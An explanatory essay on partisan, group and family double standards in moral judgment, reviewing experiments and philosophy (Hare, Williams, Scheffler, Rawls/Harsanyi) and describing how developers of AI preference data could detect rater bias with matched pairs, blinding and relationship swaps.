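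The averages in Study 2 are also uncertain. The conservative students' first answers differed in the opposite direction from the liberals', averaging 0.50 for those who began with Tyrone and −0.18 for those who began with Chip. That gap is as large as the liberals', yet conservatives in Study 1a showed no such difference with the same story. The groups averaged fewer than ten students each, so a few unusual students could have produced either gap.

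The order effect in Study 2 is therefore only suggestive by itself, but the similar results on free speech make it credible. The finding that people answered both versions alike is more secure because it doesn't depend on the faulty test.

None of the five studies appears to have a published direct replication. FORRT's *Judgment and Decision Making*, an open-science group's list of 17 studies from the journal that published the paper, does not include the paper, which means only that the list records no attempt to replicate it. In *Hagen Cumulative Science Project I* (Glöckner, Jekel and colleagues, 2018), students in Germany also set out to replicate studies from the journal, but the project's public description does not say which ones.

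### Showing matched pairs to raters

Raters' answers can look impartial to a developer when they are not. Suppose the rater in the leaflet example always sees her own party's case first. She may call that breach trivial and then, to be fair, call the other party's breach trivial too. If she had seen the other party's case first, she might have called both breaches serious. Neither a check for double standards nor a second reviewer would find an inconsistency in her answers, and the reward model would learn whichever standard the order happened to produce.

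Randomising the order prevents one party's case from setting the standard for every rater, but it doesn't remove the effect of order. Some raters become lenient about both cases and others strict about both, so what would have been a double standard within each person becomes a disagreement between people. A developer who hasn't recorded the order could easily mistake this disagreement for a difference in values.

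The data should therefore record the order in which each rater saw the two versions, and the test for bias should compare first answers. Even these become less reliable as a session goes on, because a rater who has seen a few matched pairs will probably guess what the exercise is about. Some raters should see only one version of each case, mixed in with unrelated questions.

A developer would need about 300 raters for such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a political difference as large as the one in the lifeboat study. Few developers could collect that many judgments on a single case, so most would have to pool results from many matched pairs.

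Showing both versions on one screen avoids having to put one first, but it can change what people care about. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked people to compare a more effective treatment with one that gave patients a better quality of life. People put more weight on effectiveness when they saw the treatments together than when they saw them one after the other. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, found that even the ranking of two actions in sacrificial dilemmas can reverse depending on how the researcher asks. A developer who uses a single screen should still show a comparison group one version at a time.

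None of these methods shows which of two conflicting judgments to keep. The liberals in the lifeboat study may have been unusually protective of Tyrone or unusually willing to sacrifice Chip, and the study had no version with an unnamed victim for comparison. Adding one would help a developer work out which name had changed their judgment. It would be an imperfect baseline, because readers may still imagine a particular kind of person. Hester also warns in *The moral psychology of raceless genderless strangers* that judgments about people without identities may not carry over to real cases, where people usually know something about who is involved.

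## Political allies and opponents judged for the same conduct

Political scientists have looked for the same double standard in breaches more serious than leafleting on polling day. They describe an official who bends democratic rules and vary which party gains. *Partisan or Principled?* (Teas, 2025) reports two such experiments with 2,352 Americans, and *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* (Petrova, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

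### Breaches that help one party

In the first experiment, 980 Democrats and Republicans read three invented news stories. In one, an official drastically shortened the period for voting by mail. In another, a governor ignored warnings about hacked voting machines. In the third, a governor vetoed a popular bill that the opposition had passed. The breach helped the participant's own party in some versions and hurt it in others. A control group read versions with no clear winner. Members of both parties objected less to breaches that helped their side and more to breaches that hurt it.

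Republicans objected less than Democrats to the limits on postal voting, even when their party gained nothing, and their opposition to a breach fell more sharply when their party benefited. In the second experiment, however, Democrats and Republicans responded almost identically, which gives little support to the idea that Republicans care less about democratic rules. Its 1,372 participants each read one story. The new stories were about a governor whose funding cuts closed polling places and a president who labelled a domestic political group as terrorists, which barred its members from public office. Teas thinks the earlier gap was specific to postal voting, which party leaders had spent years attacking or defending. A developer who compares Democratic and Republican raters on a single issue could similarly misjudge which side is more partisan.

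Participants also rated how democratic and how fair each action was. In the first experiment, Republicans rated breaches that helped their party as fair, but not as more democratic. If they had convinced themselves that no rule was at stake, they would probably have rated the breaches as more democratic too. They seem to have recognised the breach and considered it fair play in a political contest, which is closer to a loyalty they stand by than to a factual mistake. The evidence would be stronger if they had also called the same breach fair when it helped Democrats, or had openly defended judging the two parties differently.

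Most of these differences are in how harshly people judge such breaches, because few people approve of them at all. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* found that majorities of both parties opposed every violation of democratic norms in its survey, and that the parties never differed by more than about five percentage points. The double standard may be larger for violence. *Mind the gap* varied the parties of the attacker and the target in an experiment about a political rally. Strong partisans were nearly three times as likely to justify violence against the other party as violence against their own, and the bias was about equal in both parties.

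*It's Not Just Trump* (Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits, 2024) reports similar evidence from real politics. In surveys from 2006 to 2021, and in the researchers' own data collected under Presidents Trump and Biden, supporters of both parties tolerated more norm-breaking when their own party held the presidency. According to PsyPost's *Americans more tolerant of anti-democratic actions*, this effect accounted for about a quarter of the change in attitudes between the researchers' two surveys, averaged over sixteen kinds of norm-breaking. However, much else changes when the president does, so the comparison is not a matched pair.

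Some judgments depend much less on party. *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies* (Reins and Wiegmann) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,040 people, in which a politician's party only weakly affected whether people called a deception a lie. *Double Standards and Moral Misperceptions Among Political Partisans* (Buterbaugh, Ng and Gawronski, 2026) found no double standard in some of the judgments it collected from 455 people. The result on lying may arise because "lie" has a fairly settled meaning, while party loyalty can more easily affect what people count as a "serious breach". If so, raters might be more even-handed when they answer narrow questions than when they say which response they prefer, but neither experiment tested this.

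### Measuring leniency towards protesters

In a 2017 poll, 66% of Black Americans but only 29% of white Americans thought it appropriate for Black athletes to protest against police violence by kneeling during the national anthem. Democrats and Republicans were even further apart, at 59% and 11%. People might have been siding with their own race, with a political cause, or with both. To separate these possibilities, Reimer, Branković and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,776 people (*Double Standards in Judging Collective Action*, 2025).

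From 72 candidates, they first chose 25 actions that people disagree about, leaving out those that nearly everyone accepts, such as petitions, and those that nearly everyone rejects, such as threatening to attack the public. They included disrupting traffic, for example, because 23% of people in a preliminary study considered it acceptable at least sometimes. In each experiment, participants read about a group of protesters and said whether each of the 25 actions was an acceptable way for that group to protest.

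The researchers analysed the answers with an item response model, a type of model also used in educational testing to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates how lenient a rater is from how acceptable an action is:

P(rater j accepts action i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(θⱼ + βᵢ)))

In this formula, θⱼ is the rater's leniency, βᵢ is the action's acceptability, and αᵢ is how sharply the action divides lenient raters from strict ones. The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, but the sum of leniency and acceptability replaces the difference between two scores. If α = 1, a rater of average leniency (θ = 0) has a 50% chance of accepting an action whose acceptability is 0, and a 78% chance if its acceptability is 1.28.

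A double standard appears in this model as a change in θ when the protesters or their cause change but the actions do not. Reimer and colleagues express leniency in standard deviations, so a shift of 0.5 means raters became more lenient by half the typical spread between people. The effect on a particular answer depends on α. For an action that the average rater accepts half the time, a shift of 0.9 raises the chance of acceptance to 71% if α is 1 and to 96% if α is 3.6.

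The model summarises the double standard as one number and assumes that each action is equally acceptable whatever the cause. If raters excused their own side's roadblocks but not its insults, the estimate would blend the two and hide the difference.

Each participant judged only one group of protesters, but the experiments can still show that some people would reverse their judgment, because the answers were yes or no and the researchers assigned the versions at random. Suppose 60% of participants asked about one cause accept a roadblock, and 45% of those asked about the opposite cause do. Unless the gap is due to chance, at least 15% of people would change their answer depending on the cause. Differences in average severity ratings do not support that inference.

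The table shows the estimated shifts in leniency, in standard deviations.

| Subject of the protest | People | Shift towards one's own group | Shift towards one's own political side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job security (UK) | 443 | 0.00 (class) | Not tested, since all protests had the same aim |
| Police funding (US) | 1,600 | 0.01 (race) | Found among liberals but not conservatives |
| Abortion (US) | 733 | 0.14 (gender) | 0.90 among liberals, 0.24 among conservatives |

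In the first experiment, people in working-class and professional jobs read about a bill that would make it easier to dismiss workers in one of those two kinds of job. Participants identified much more with workers like themselves but were no more lenient towards protesters from their own class. Both classes were slightly more lenient towards working-class protesters. The second experiment varied whether the protesters were mostly Black or white and whether they supported or opposed cuts to police funding. Neither Black nor white participants favoured protesters of their own race.

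The abortion experiment, which did not vary the protesters' gender, tested whether women were especially lenient towards people protesting against abortion restrictions, which mainly affect women. The results showed some sign of this, but participants' politics mattered much more. Liberal men favoured protests against restrictions by 0.76, and conservative women favoured protests supporting them by 0.30.

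Liberals showed the larger double standard in this experiment, but that does not mean they are more partisan in general. Reimer and colleagues suggest that conservatives may see disruptive protest as a threat to social order whatever its aim, which would make them stricter with their own side. The conservatives were also less united about abortion. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose restrictions) to 5 (strongly support them), liberals averaged 1.28 and conservatives 3.77. Some conservatives were therefore judging protests for a cause that most conservatives supported but they themselves did not.

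Agreeing with the protesters did not by itself reliably predict leniency in the police-funding experiment. Conservatives tended to be strict about protests on both sides, so when the protesters opposed the cuts, many of the people who agreed with them also disliked disruptive protest. Their strictness would partly cancel the effect of agreement among liberals.

It is also debatable whether a shift of this kind is a double standard. Most people in the name-change experiments said that a victim's race should make no difference, but many would say that a protest's cause should matter. Someone who thinks disruption must be in proportion to the wrong it opposes can consistently accept a roadblock for one cause and reject it for another. Reimer and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that people judge protest as a means to an end. A developer could ask raters beforehand whether the cause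 should count. A rater who says yes may be applying a principle, though one that will usually favor her own side.

The experiments also don't show whether people were loyal to the cause or to the political camp associated with it, because real movements combine the two. If a party changed its position, a loyal party supporter might judge the same protest differently, while someone committed to the cause should not.

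### Loyalty to groups with no cause

Researchers can study group loyalty separately from politics by using minimal groups, which they create on some trivial basis. Valdesolo and DeSteno (2007) found that people judged the same selfish act as less unfair when they or a member of their own group had committed it than when an outsider had. This suggested that almost any shared label could produce a double standard.

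Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel tested that finding in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (2024). They repeated the experiment online with minimal groups and 610 Americans, and ran a version with political groups and 606 Democrats and Republicans. Neither experiment reproduced the original findings, but both showed other group biases. People favoured their own group in the minimal-group experiment and treated the other group more harshly in the political one.

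The original result is therefore not good evidence about how raters will behave, although group loyalty may still affect them. The two biases that the replication found would need different corrections. The developer should distrust raters' lenient judgments if they are too kind to their own party, and their severe judgments if they are too harsh on the other. To tell which bias is present, the developer needs a neutral case, as with the victims' names. In this case, that is someone who belongs to neither party.

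### Bias or prior belief

The evidence so far shows that people judge allies and opponents differently. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments, with more than 18,000 participants in total, to estimate how large such differences are. In each experiment, people judged closely matched information that either suited or challenged their politics. In one, Democrats and Republicans rated the same welfare policy after reading that one party or the other supported it. In another, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated studies with the same methods but opposite results.

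The average correlation between how well something fit people's politics and how favourably they judged it was .245, equivalent to about half a standard deviation. It was .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives, a difference that could easily be chance. These averages cover judgments of policies and scientific studies as well as conduct, so they are only a rough guide to how much political allegiance affects judgments of a politician's misconduct.

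The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected to the analysis. According to *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, by Ditto, Clark and colleagues, one of Baron and Jost's criticisms was that the choice of studies favoured finding equal bias on both sides. Another criticism, which challenges the whole method, is that treating matched information differently need not be a bias, because a person with good reason to believe something can reasonably be suspicious of evidence against it.

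A calculation supports this objection. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a policy works, and she sees a study that is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a worthless one gets it half the time. If the study finds that the policy works, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence) raises her probability that the study is sound from 50% to 62%. If it finds the opposite, the probability falls to 26%. Her view of the same methods therefore depends on the result, even though she has not favoured anyone.

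The same reasoning applies to conduct. A rater who has seen her own party's volunteers follow the rules for years may reasonably suspect that their leafleting was a misunderstanding. Whether that suspicion is fair depends on how good her evidence is.

Ditto and colleagues reply that such reasoning can trap people in their existing beliefs. In the same calculation, the reader's confidence in the policy should fall from 90% to 79% once she allows for the possibility that the unwelcome study is worthless. But suppose she first lowers her estimate of the chance that the study is sound to 26% because of its result, and then uses that estimate to decide how much the result should change her confidence in the policy. Her confidence falls only to 85%, because she has counted her prior belief twice. If she does this with every unwelcome study, she will learn from them much too slowly.

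The other part of the reply is that prior beliefs can reasonably affect whether a reader believes a result, but have much less bearing on whether a sample was large enough, since the sample is the same size whatever the result. Many of the experiments in the meta-analysis, however, asked broader questions, such as whether people supported a policy. For those questions, a party's endorsement could be useful information to someone who usually agrees with that party.

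### Judging before the result is known

Blinding, or hiding information that should not affect a judgment, offers a more direct test. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,010 people. Celniker and Ditto (2024) later published them as a journal article, *Of preferences and priors*. Participants read about the methods of a politically sensitive study and rated how good those methods were. They were randomly assigned to give their ratings either before or after learning the result. People who do not know the result cannot favour or punish the study for it, so their ratings serve as a benchmark.

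In one experiment, 466 participants first said how strongly they supported the death penalty. They then read about a study that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty. They rated features of the study, such as its sample size and its use of murder rates to measure violent crime. Half of them saw the result before rating, which was that the death-penalty state had the lower murder rate in eight of the ten pairs.

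Among people who knew the result, each extra point of support for the death penalty on a seven-point scale was associated with a quality rating 0.26 points higher. Among those who did not know it, the figure was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a second experiment, 463 people judged a study that found trigger warnings ineffective. Knowing the result also made supporters of trigger warnings judge the methods more harshly, although the effect was about half as large.

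In the death-penalty experiment, people who opposed the death penalty marked the study down once they knew its result, while strong supporters rated it about the same either way. Across the four experiments, Celniker found that people marked down unwelcome evidence more than they marked up welcome evidence. Blinding people to the results also changed how credible they later found unwelcome ones and how they updated their beliefs.

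Celniker concludes that these experiments rule out the view that people evaluate political evidence purely impartially. The experiments do show that the result affected the ratings, but they don't settle whether it should have. The reader in the calculation above would also give different ratings before and after seeing a result. Such a change is harder to defend on the specific questions about sample size and measurement. But the researcher averaged the answers to those questions with answers to more general ones, such as how valid the results would be, where it is more reasonable to use prior beliefs. *Of preferences and priors* also reports that people's preferences and factual expectations each biased the ratings independently, so wanting a result seems to matter beyond expecting it.

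### Teams assigned at random

Democrats and Republicans differ in what they know as well as what they want. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, removed the difference in knowledge by giving people new loyalties at random. The two experiments had 1,411 American participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a fake personality test that placed them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements were true or false. Some statements flattered one of the countries, such as the claim that Spain had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

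The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates two reasons people get such answers wrong. A person may be poor at telling true statements from false ones, or she may have a low threshold for answering "true" and so accept more statements of both kinds. Participants had a lower threshold for statements that favoured their team. This is similar to the shift in leniency in the protest experiments, but it concerns facts. Random assignment should make the teams equally knowledgeable on average, and the researchers found no difference in prior knowledge, so differences in what participants knew cannot easily explain the result.

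The experiments therefore show that loyalty alone can change what people accept as true, but not how much of the gap between real partisans comes from loyalty. Political identities are usually stronger than one formed in a few minutes on Team Spain, but real partisans also have years of different news and experience. The finding also complicates the view that a reversal reflects different factual beliefs. A rater may sincerely believe that her party's volunteers misread the rule, yet believe it partly because they are her party's volunteers.

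### Blinding people who rate AI responses

The blinding experiments used scientific studies, so it is unclear how well blinding would work for AI responses. The simplest version would remove the parties' names. A rater could read that volunteers "from one of the two parties" handed out leaflets, then choose between an answer that calls the breach trivial and one that calls it serious. She could still be too lenient or too strict, but she could not apply a different standard to each party.

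When a response argues for a politically sensitive conclusion, a developer could have raters judge its sources and methods before seeing the conclusion. Randomly assigning half of the raters to this blinded version is better than asking everyone to rate twice, because people may stick to their first answer to look consistent. The developer can then compare blinded and unblinded ratings among raters with similar politics. This would help the developer decide which of two conflicting judgments to keep. Suppose raters give an argument 5 out of 7 when they do not know its conclusion, 5 when the conclusion suits them and 3 when it does not. Averaging the two unblinded ratings would give 4, which still includes half of the two-point penalty for an unwelcome conclusion.

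Blinding fails when the content reveals the side. Most American raters could guess which party favours limits on postal voting, even if a developer carefully removed the names. He can check for this by asking raters to guess the party afterwards and seeing whether they do better than chance. He also can't hide the verdict when it is the only difference between two responses. In the leaflet example, he can hide whose volunteers broke the rule, but not whether a response calls the breach trivial. Where blinding is impossible, he may have to combine judgments across political sides, as the Community Notes system on the social network X does.

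In other cases, hiding the party also hides relevant information. If one party's volunteers had already received two warnings, a rater should know that, and the developer can say so without naming the party. But a rater who thinks the justice of a cause affects which protests are acceptable needs to know the cause, and the developer can't state it without revealing the party. If a rater stands by her leniency towards her own side, hiding the party would overrule her view rather than correct an error.

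## Favouring one's own as a principle people stand by

Some raters would defend their leniency towards their own party if a developer asked, and many more would probably defend favouring their own family. Family loyalty is therefore a good case for studying reversals that are not mistakes and how a developer could recognise them.

### Harm by and to family members

In *Does it matter who harmed whom?*, McKee, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked 6,354 people in Brazil, China, Korea, Romania, the UK and the US to judge short stories about one person hurting another. Some participants read about emotional harm, such as a woman mocking a man whose girlfriend had left him. Others read about physical harm, such as a woman pouring hot coffee on a man who had insulted her. Each story had four versions, because the wrongdoer and the victim could each be an insider, such as the participant's relative,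 or an outsider, such as a stranger.

Each participant read four stories, one for each combination, and rated how wrong each act was, from 1 to 100. They also rated how close they felt to the wrongdoer and to the victim, from 1 to 5. The table shows how many points more wrong each combination seemed than an outsider harming an outsider, for someone who felt equally close to both people.

| Who harmed whom | Emotional harm | Physical harm |
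|---|---|---|
| Insider harmed insider | 1.88 | 2.25 |
| Insider harmed outsider | 5.33 | 2.33 |
| Outsider harmed insider | 4.81 | 6.15 |

McKee and colleagues conclude that people judge outsiders who do harm more harshly than insiders who do. Their estimates support this only when the victim was an insider. When the victim was an outsider, participants were harsher on insiders who did harm. Psychologists call this the black sheep effect, in which people are especially hard on members of their own group who break its norms.

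Few people feel as close to a stranger as to a relative, so these estimates describe an unusual participant. A more typical one might feel three points closer to her relative than to the stranger. The researchers' model predicts that she would rate her relative's insult to the stranger about 5 points less wrong than the stranger's insult to her relative. For physical harm, the gap is about 7 points. She favours her relative but still condemns what the relative did, and more strongly than if one stranger had done it to another.

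The model assumes that these gaps are the same in every country, so it cannot show whether people in some countries favour insiders more. It does show that countries differed in how severely people judged overall, and that these differences were larger than the insider gaps. Brazilians, for example, rated emotional harm about 15 points more wrong than Americans or Chinese participants did.

### Protecting relatives who do wrong

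Loyalty is easier to see in what people would do about a relative's wrongdoing. In experiments Persaud describes in *Am I my brother's keeper*, people favoured a brother over a stranger as far as the circumstances allowed, even when this conflicted with a duty to report a crime. *The Relational Nature of Punishment* found, in five preregistered experiments with 2,170 people, that participants wanted less punishment from the authorities for people close to them, but were more likely to confront and punish those people themselves. A rater who feels this way might prefer advice to talk to a brother over advice to call the police, without thinking the offence trivial.

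It is less clear whether people think all this protection is right. *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021) examined that question, and its title suggests that people would go further for those they love than they think they should. *When push comes shove loyalty trumps justice*, a summary of ten experiments published by the social psychology society SPSP, reports that people protected loved ones more than strangers, and that this gap grew as the crime became more serious. This result does not settle whether people are following a principle of loyalty. A more serious crime does more harm to others, which might be expected to weaken such a principle, but it also exposes the loved one to a greater punishment.

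People also disagree about what loyalty requires. Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, asked 697 people in the United States and Japan to imagine a police officer questioning them about a crime they had seen someone they knew commit. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how likely they were to protect that person. Americans averaged 4.51 for someone close and 3.45 for someone distant, while Japanese participants averaged 3.56 and 3.15. Americans tended to say that keeping quiet was loyal, while Japanese participants were more likely to say that telling the officer was loyal.

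Better evidence that people endorse family loyalty comes from judgments about other people's families. In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) had 209 Americans judge characters in stories. In one, a stranger and a cousin John has not spoken to in years are both moving into flats down the hall from him, and he helps only one of them with her furniture. Across stories of this kind, participants rated characters who helped the relative 5.35 out of 7 for moral goodness, and those who helped the stranger 4.91. Participants rated helping a stranger slightly higher than helping a relative only when nobody else needed help.

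The participants had nothing to gain from John's choice, so self-interest can't explain their answers. They seem to believe that people in general have special obligations to their relatives. *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017) reports similar results, including for life-or-death choices, where participants judged people who acted impartially to be less moral than those who favoured someone close.

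### The philosophical case for partiality

In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) describes ordinary morality as "profoundly partial" in some respects, because it lets people put their families or compatriots ahead of distant strangers. He contrasts it with utilitarianism, which requires people to maximise total welfare and count everyone's welfare equally. *Impartial beneficence predicts greater and more uniform concern* (2025) found that people drawn to impartial concern cared much more than average about distant people while still caring a great deal about those close to them.

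The best-known defence of partiality comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, Williams says he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife. Williams argues more broadly that attachments like this give people reasons to go on living, so a morality that always required people to set them aside would undermine their reasons to care about anything, including morality.

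In "Relationships and Responsibilities" (1997), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means seeing the friend's needs as giving you reasons to act that a stranger's similar needs would not. He thinks a relationship creates these special duties only if people have good reason to value it, so belonging to a criminal gang would not automatically create duties to its members.

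Scheffler also takes seriously the objection that partiality can disadvantage people outside the relationship. If well-connected people owe each other extra help, those with rich and capable friends gain even more, while people without such friends fall further behind. This is a reason to limit partiality where people compete for jobs, school places or public money, though it doesn't show that partiality is always wrong.

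### Hare's demand for consistency

R. M. Hare, another British philosopher, held that moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that anyone who calls an act right must say the same of every act like it in all relevant respects, whoever is involved. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagines that A owes money to B, and B owes money to C, in a place where creditors can have debtors imprisoned. If B says he ought to have A imprisoned, he must accept that C ought to have B imprisoned, unless he can point to a relevant difference between the two debts.

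This rules out only some kinds of favouritism. It rules out "Everyone should put Anna first", which depends on who Anna is, but not "Parents may put their own child first", which names no one and applies to every parent. A mother who holds the second principle can consistently favour her daughter Anna, provided she accepts the same conduct from other parents, including when Anna loses out.

That reconciles Hare with Williams and Scheffler on much of what people may do, though they still disagree about why. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare defends everyday principles such as looking after one's own children because people do more good overall by following them, with everyone counted equally. Williams would say that a parent who needs this justification also has one thought too many. Developers can use Hare's demand for consistency without settling this dispute, because a rater can meet it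 whatever she thinks ultimately justifies loyalty.

### Swapping the whole relationship

Hare's requirement suggests a test for raters. Suppose a rater's brother owns a bakery and has one summer job to offer. He gives it to his own daughter instead of a neighbour's equally suitable daughter, and the rater thinks this is fine. A developer could change the case in two ways:

| Version | Who decides | Who gets the job | Who misses out |
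|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rater's brother | His daughter | Neighbour's daughter |
| Names swapped | Rater's brother | Neighbour's daughter | His daughter |
| Relationship swapped | Neighbour | Neighbour's daughter | Brother's daughter |

The rater's disapproval of the second version reveals little, because that version removes the family tie that she thinks justified the choice. The third version keeps the tie and changes only whose family it is. If she still approves when her niece misses out, she holds a principle of loyalty. If she now calls the choice nepotism, she is favouring her own family, unless she believes the two cases differ in some other way.

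The developer should ask whether the neighbour did anything wrong, not whether the rater is happy with the result. She can consistently think he was entitled to hire his daughter and still wish he had hired her own niece.

The leaflet case is different because the volunteers help their own party in both versions, so changing the party already swaps the whole relationship. A rater fails the test if she calls the breach trivial when her party commits it and serious when the other party does, unless she thinks the facts differ. By the same reasoning, people are favouring a party if they excuse an official for bending the rules to help his own party but condemn an opponent for doing the same.

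The rater might reply that her principle is about judging, and that supporters may judge their own side more leniently. The developer can reverse the parties here too, by showing her the marks of a rater from the other party who excused that party's volunteers and condemned hers, and asking whether that rater judged acceptably. If she says yes, she applies her principle to both sides, but if she says no, she is claiming a privilege for her own party.

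People may pass the test by approving of the neighbour's choice only to look consistent. The developer can reduce this risk by taking the same precautions as with other matched pairs and by leaving a few days between the two versions. Accepting an imagined loss is also easier than accepting a real one, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

One failure is weak evidence, however, because some judgments flip within a week. At the 14% rate that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, a rater who sincerely held the principle would fail three or more of six unrelated pairs about 4% of the time. Three failures that all favour her own side would therefore be fairly strong evidence that she does not sincerely hold it. Raters also need to be tested individually. McManus (2023) warns in *From Moral Psychology to Methods Morale* that a difference between group averages need not hold for the individuals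 in the group.

*Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes vs. Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) contrasts swapping places with another way to get people to consider outsiders. The ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi urged people to extend the concern they already feel for those nearby to people further away. A rater could start from how much she wants her niece to get the job and then consider that the neighbour's daughter matters just as much to the neighbour's family. This might make the rater fairer, but it would not reveal which principle she had been following.

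### Where the test gives no clear answer

The test depends on how the relationship is described, and Hare's requirement does not determine which description is right. A rater may accept that citizens of every country can put their compatriots first when giving aid. But if she excuses her own army for an attack that she condemns in an enemy, she may say that the relevant principle is loyalty to a country defending itself. To swap the whole relationship, the developer would have to describe an enemy that is also defending itself, and she may reject that description as false. Her answer would then depend on disputed facts about the war as well as on loyalty.

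Helping compatriots first also differs from caring less about harm to foreigners. Many of the students who told Uhlmann and colleagues that a victim's nationality should not count could still think a government should spend more on its own citizens than on people abroad.

A similar problem arises if a liberal cites past injustice as a reason for protecting Tyrone more than Chip. If a developer swaps only the names, the comparison leaves out the history of slavery and segregation. If the developer swaps the history too, the liberal has to imagine a country where white people suffered these wrongs, and it is hard to know how much weight to give her answer. The developer could ask about real groups with comparable histories elsewhere, though people will disagree about which histories are comparable.

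A rater who would let every professor favour relatives is consistent and so passes the test, but most people would still think her wrong. In their last study, McManus and colleagues described a professor who can meet only one of two students who want advice about graduate school, one of whom is her cousin's daughter. Participants judged professors and others in roles that demand impartiality as morally better when they helped the stranger instead of the relative.

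The same objection may apply to raters. A mother can reasonably put her son first, but when she rates responses for a system that serves the public, her role is more like that of someone marking exams. A developer can ask raters to set their loyalties aside, and many may accept this as part of the job without changing their view of what they owe their families.

A few people pass the test because their principle is extreme. Hare discussed a fanatical Nazi who would accept his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. Swapping positions would not show such a person to be partial, because he applies his principle consistently. To justify refusing to train a model on that principle, a developer needs other grounds, such as the harm it would cause.

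### An assistant for people with opposed loyalties

An assistant can apply a principle of loyalty to everyone who uses it. If it helps one mother write the best honest application for her daughter's school place, it can do the same for the mother of a rival applicant. This treats both families alike, even though each mother wants an advantage for her own child. An assistant could not favour one political party under the same principle, because helping that party's supporters against the others would break the principle for half of its users.

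This reasoning applies to helping users with their own aims, but not to questions of fact or to verdicts. If supporters of both parties ask how serious the leafleting was, the assistant should not tell each of them that only the other side's breach mattered, even if all its raters sincerely believe in judging their own side more leniently. If the school asks the assistant to choose between the two daughters, the assistant is in the professor's position and should ignore which mother it has helped. The right answer to some requests, such as a question about which religious holidays to observe, does depend on the user's group.

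Advice about loyalty itself is harder. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six language models, most of them from 2025, on stories about someone who witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. On average, the models answered more than 90% of the time that reporting the crime was right, and just as often that they would report it themselves. When the researchers asked whether people report such crimes, the models answered yes only about half the time, and less often when the wrongdoer was close to the witness.

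The paper treats this gap as a possible source of misalignment. But a model has no brother to protect, so its answer to "Do you report it?" unsurprisingly resembles its answer about what is right. People also sometimes protect relatives more than they think they should, and an assistant that copied their behaviour would copy what they consider their own failures. It would be better to compare the model's answers with what people think is right, but the only human judgments in this study came from four annotators.

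An assistant can suggest options other than reporting a relative or protecting him. In another of Baldwin and colleagues' studies, people described in their own words what they would do if someone close to them committed a crime. Japanese participants were much more likely than Americans to say they would try to persuade the person to put things right, for example by going to the police. When a user asks what to do about her brother's crime, the assistant could suggest this if nobody is in immediate danger, and explain what his victims stand to lose if she keeps quiet. It should give the same advice if the user's family was the victim and the user asks what the offender's sister ought to do.

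## Choosing rules without knowing whom they will favour

People sometimes approve of a rule for everyone else but don't want to live under it themselves. Self-driving cars are a well-known example, because they may occasionally have to choose between killing their passengers and killing people on the road. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans, each with between 182 and 451 people. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked how to program such cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), they gave a median answer of 85. Approval depended on how many people the sacrifice would save. In the second survey, only 23% approved of it when it would save a single pedestrian.

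People answered differently about cars they might buy. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding alone or with someone else, such as a family member. Even with a relative in the car, they rated the morality of the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale. But on a scale from 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points when they judged its morality, 50 when they judged it for other people's cars, and 33 when they considered buying a car that used it.

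People also did not want a law requiring everyone to have the same kind of car, even though it would remove the temptation to let others make the sacrifice. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

Calling a car moral and wanting to buy it are answers to different questions, so someone who does the first but not the second has not reversed a judgment. A person can admire a sacrifice without being willing to make it. The difference still matters for preference data, because an evaluator who marks the response she "prefers" could be judging what is good for society or what she wants for herself. Having people choose a rule before they know how it will affect them is one way to separate the two.

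### Two versions of the veil of ignorance

Philosophers describe this as choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Someone who might turn out to be the passenger or any of the ten pedestrians has no selfish reason to favour passengers as such. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls each built a theory on this idea but disagreed about what a person behind the veil should assume.

Harsanyi's chooser assumes she has an equal chance of being anyone the rule affects. If there are n people, and u₁ to uₙ stand for how well off each would be, her expected welfare is:

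(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

This is also the group's average welfare, so by choosing what is best for herself she picks the rule with the highest average.

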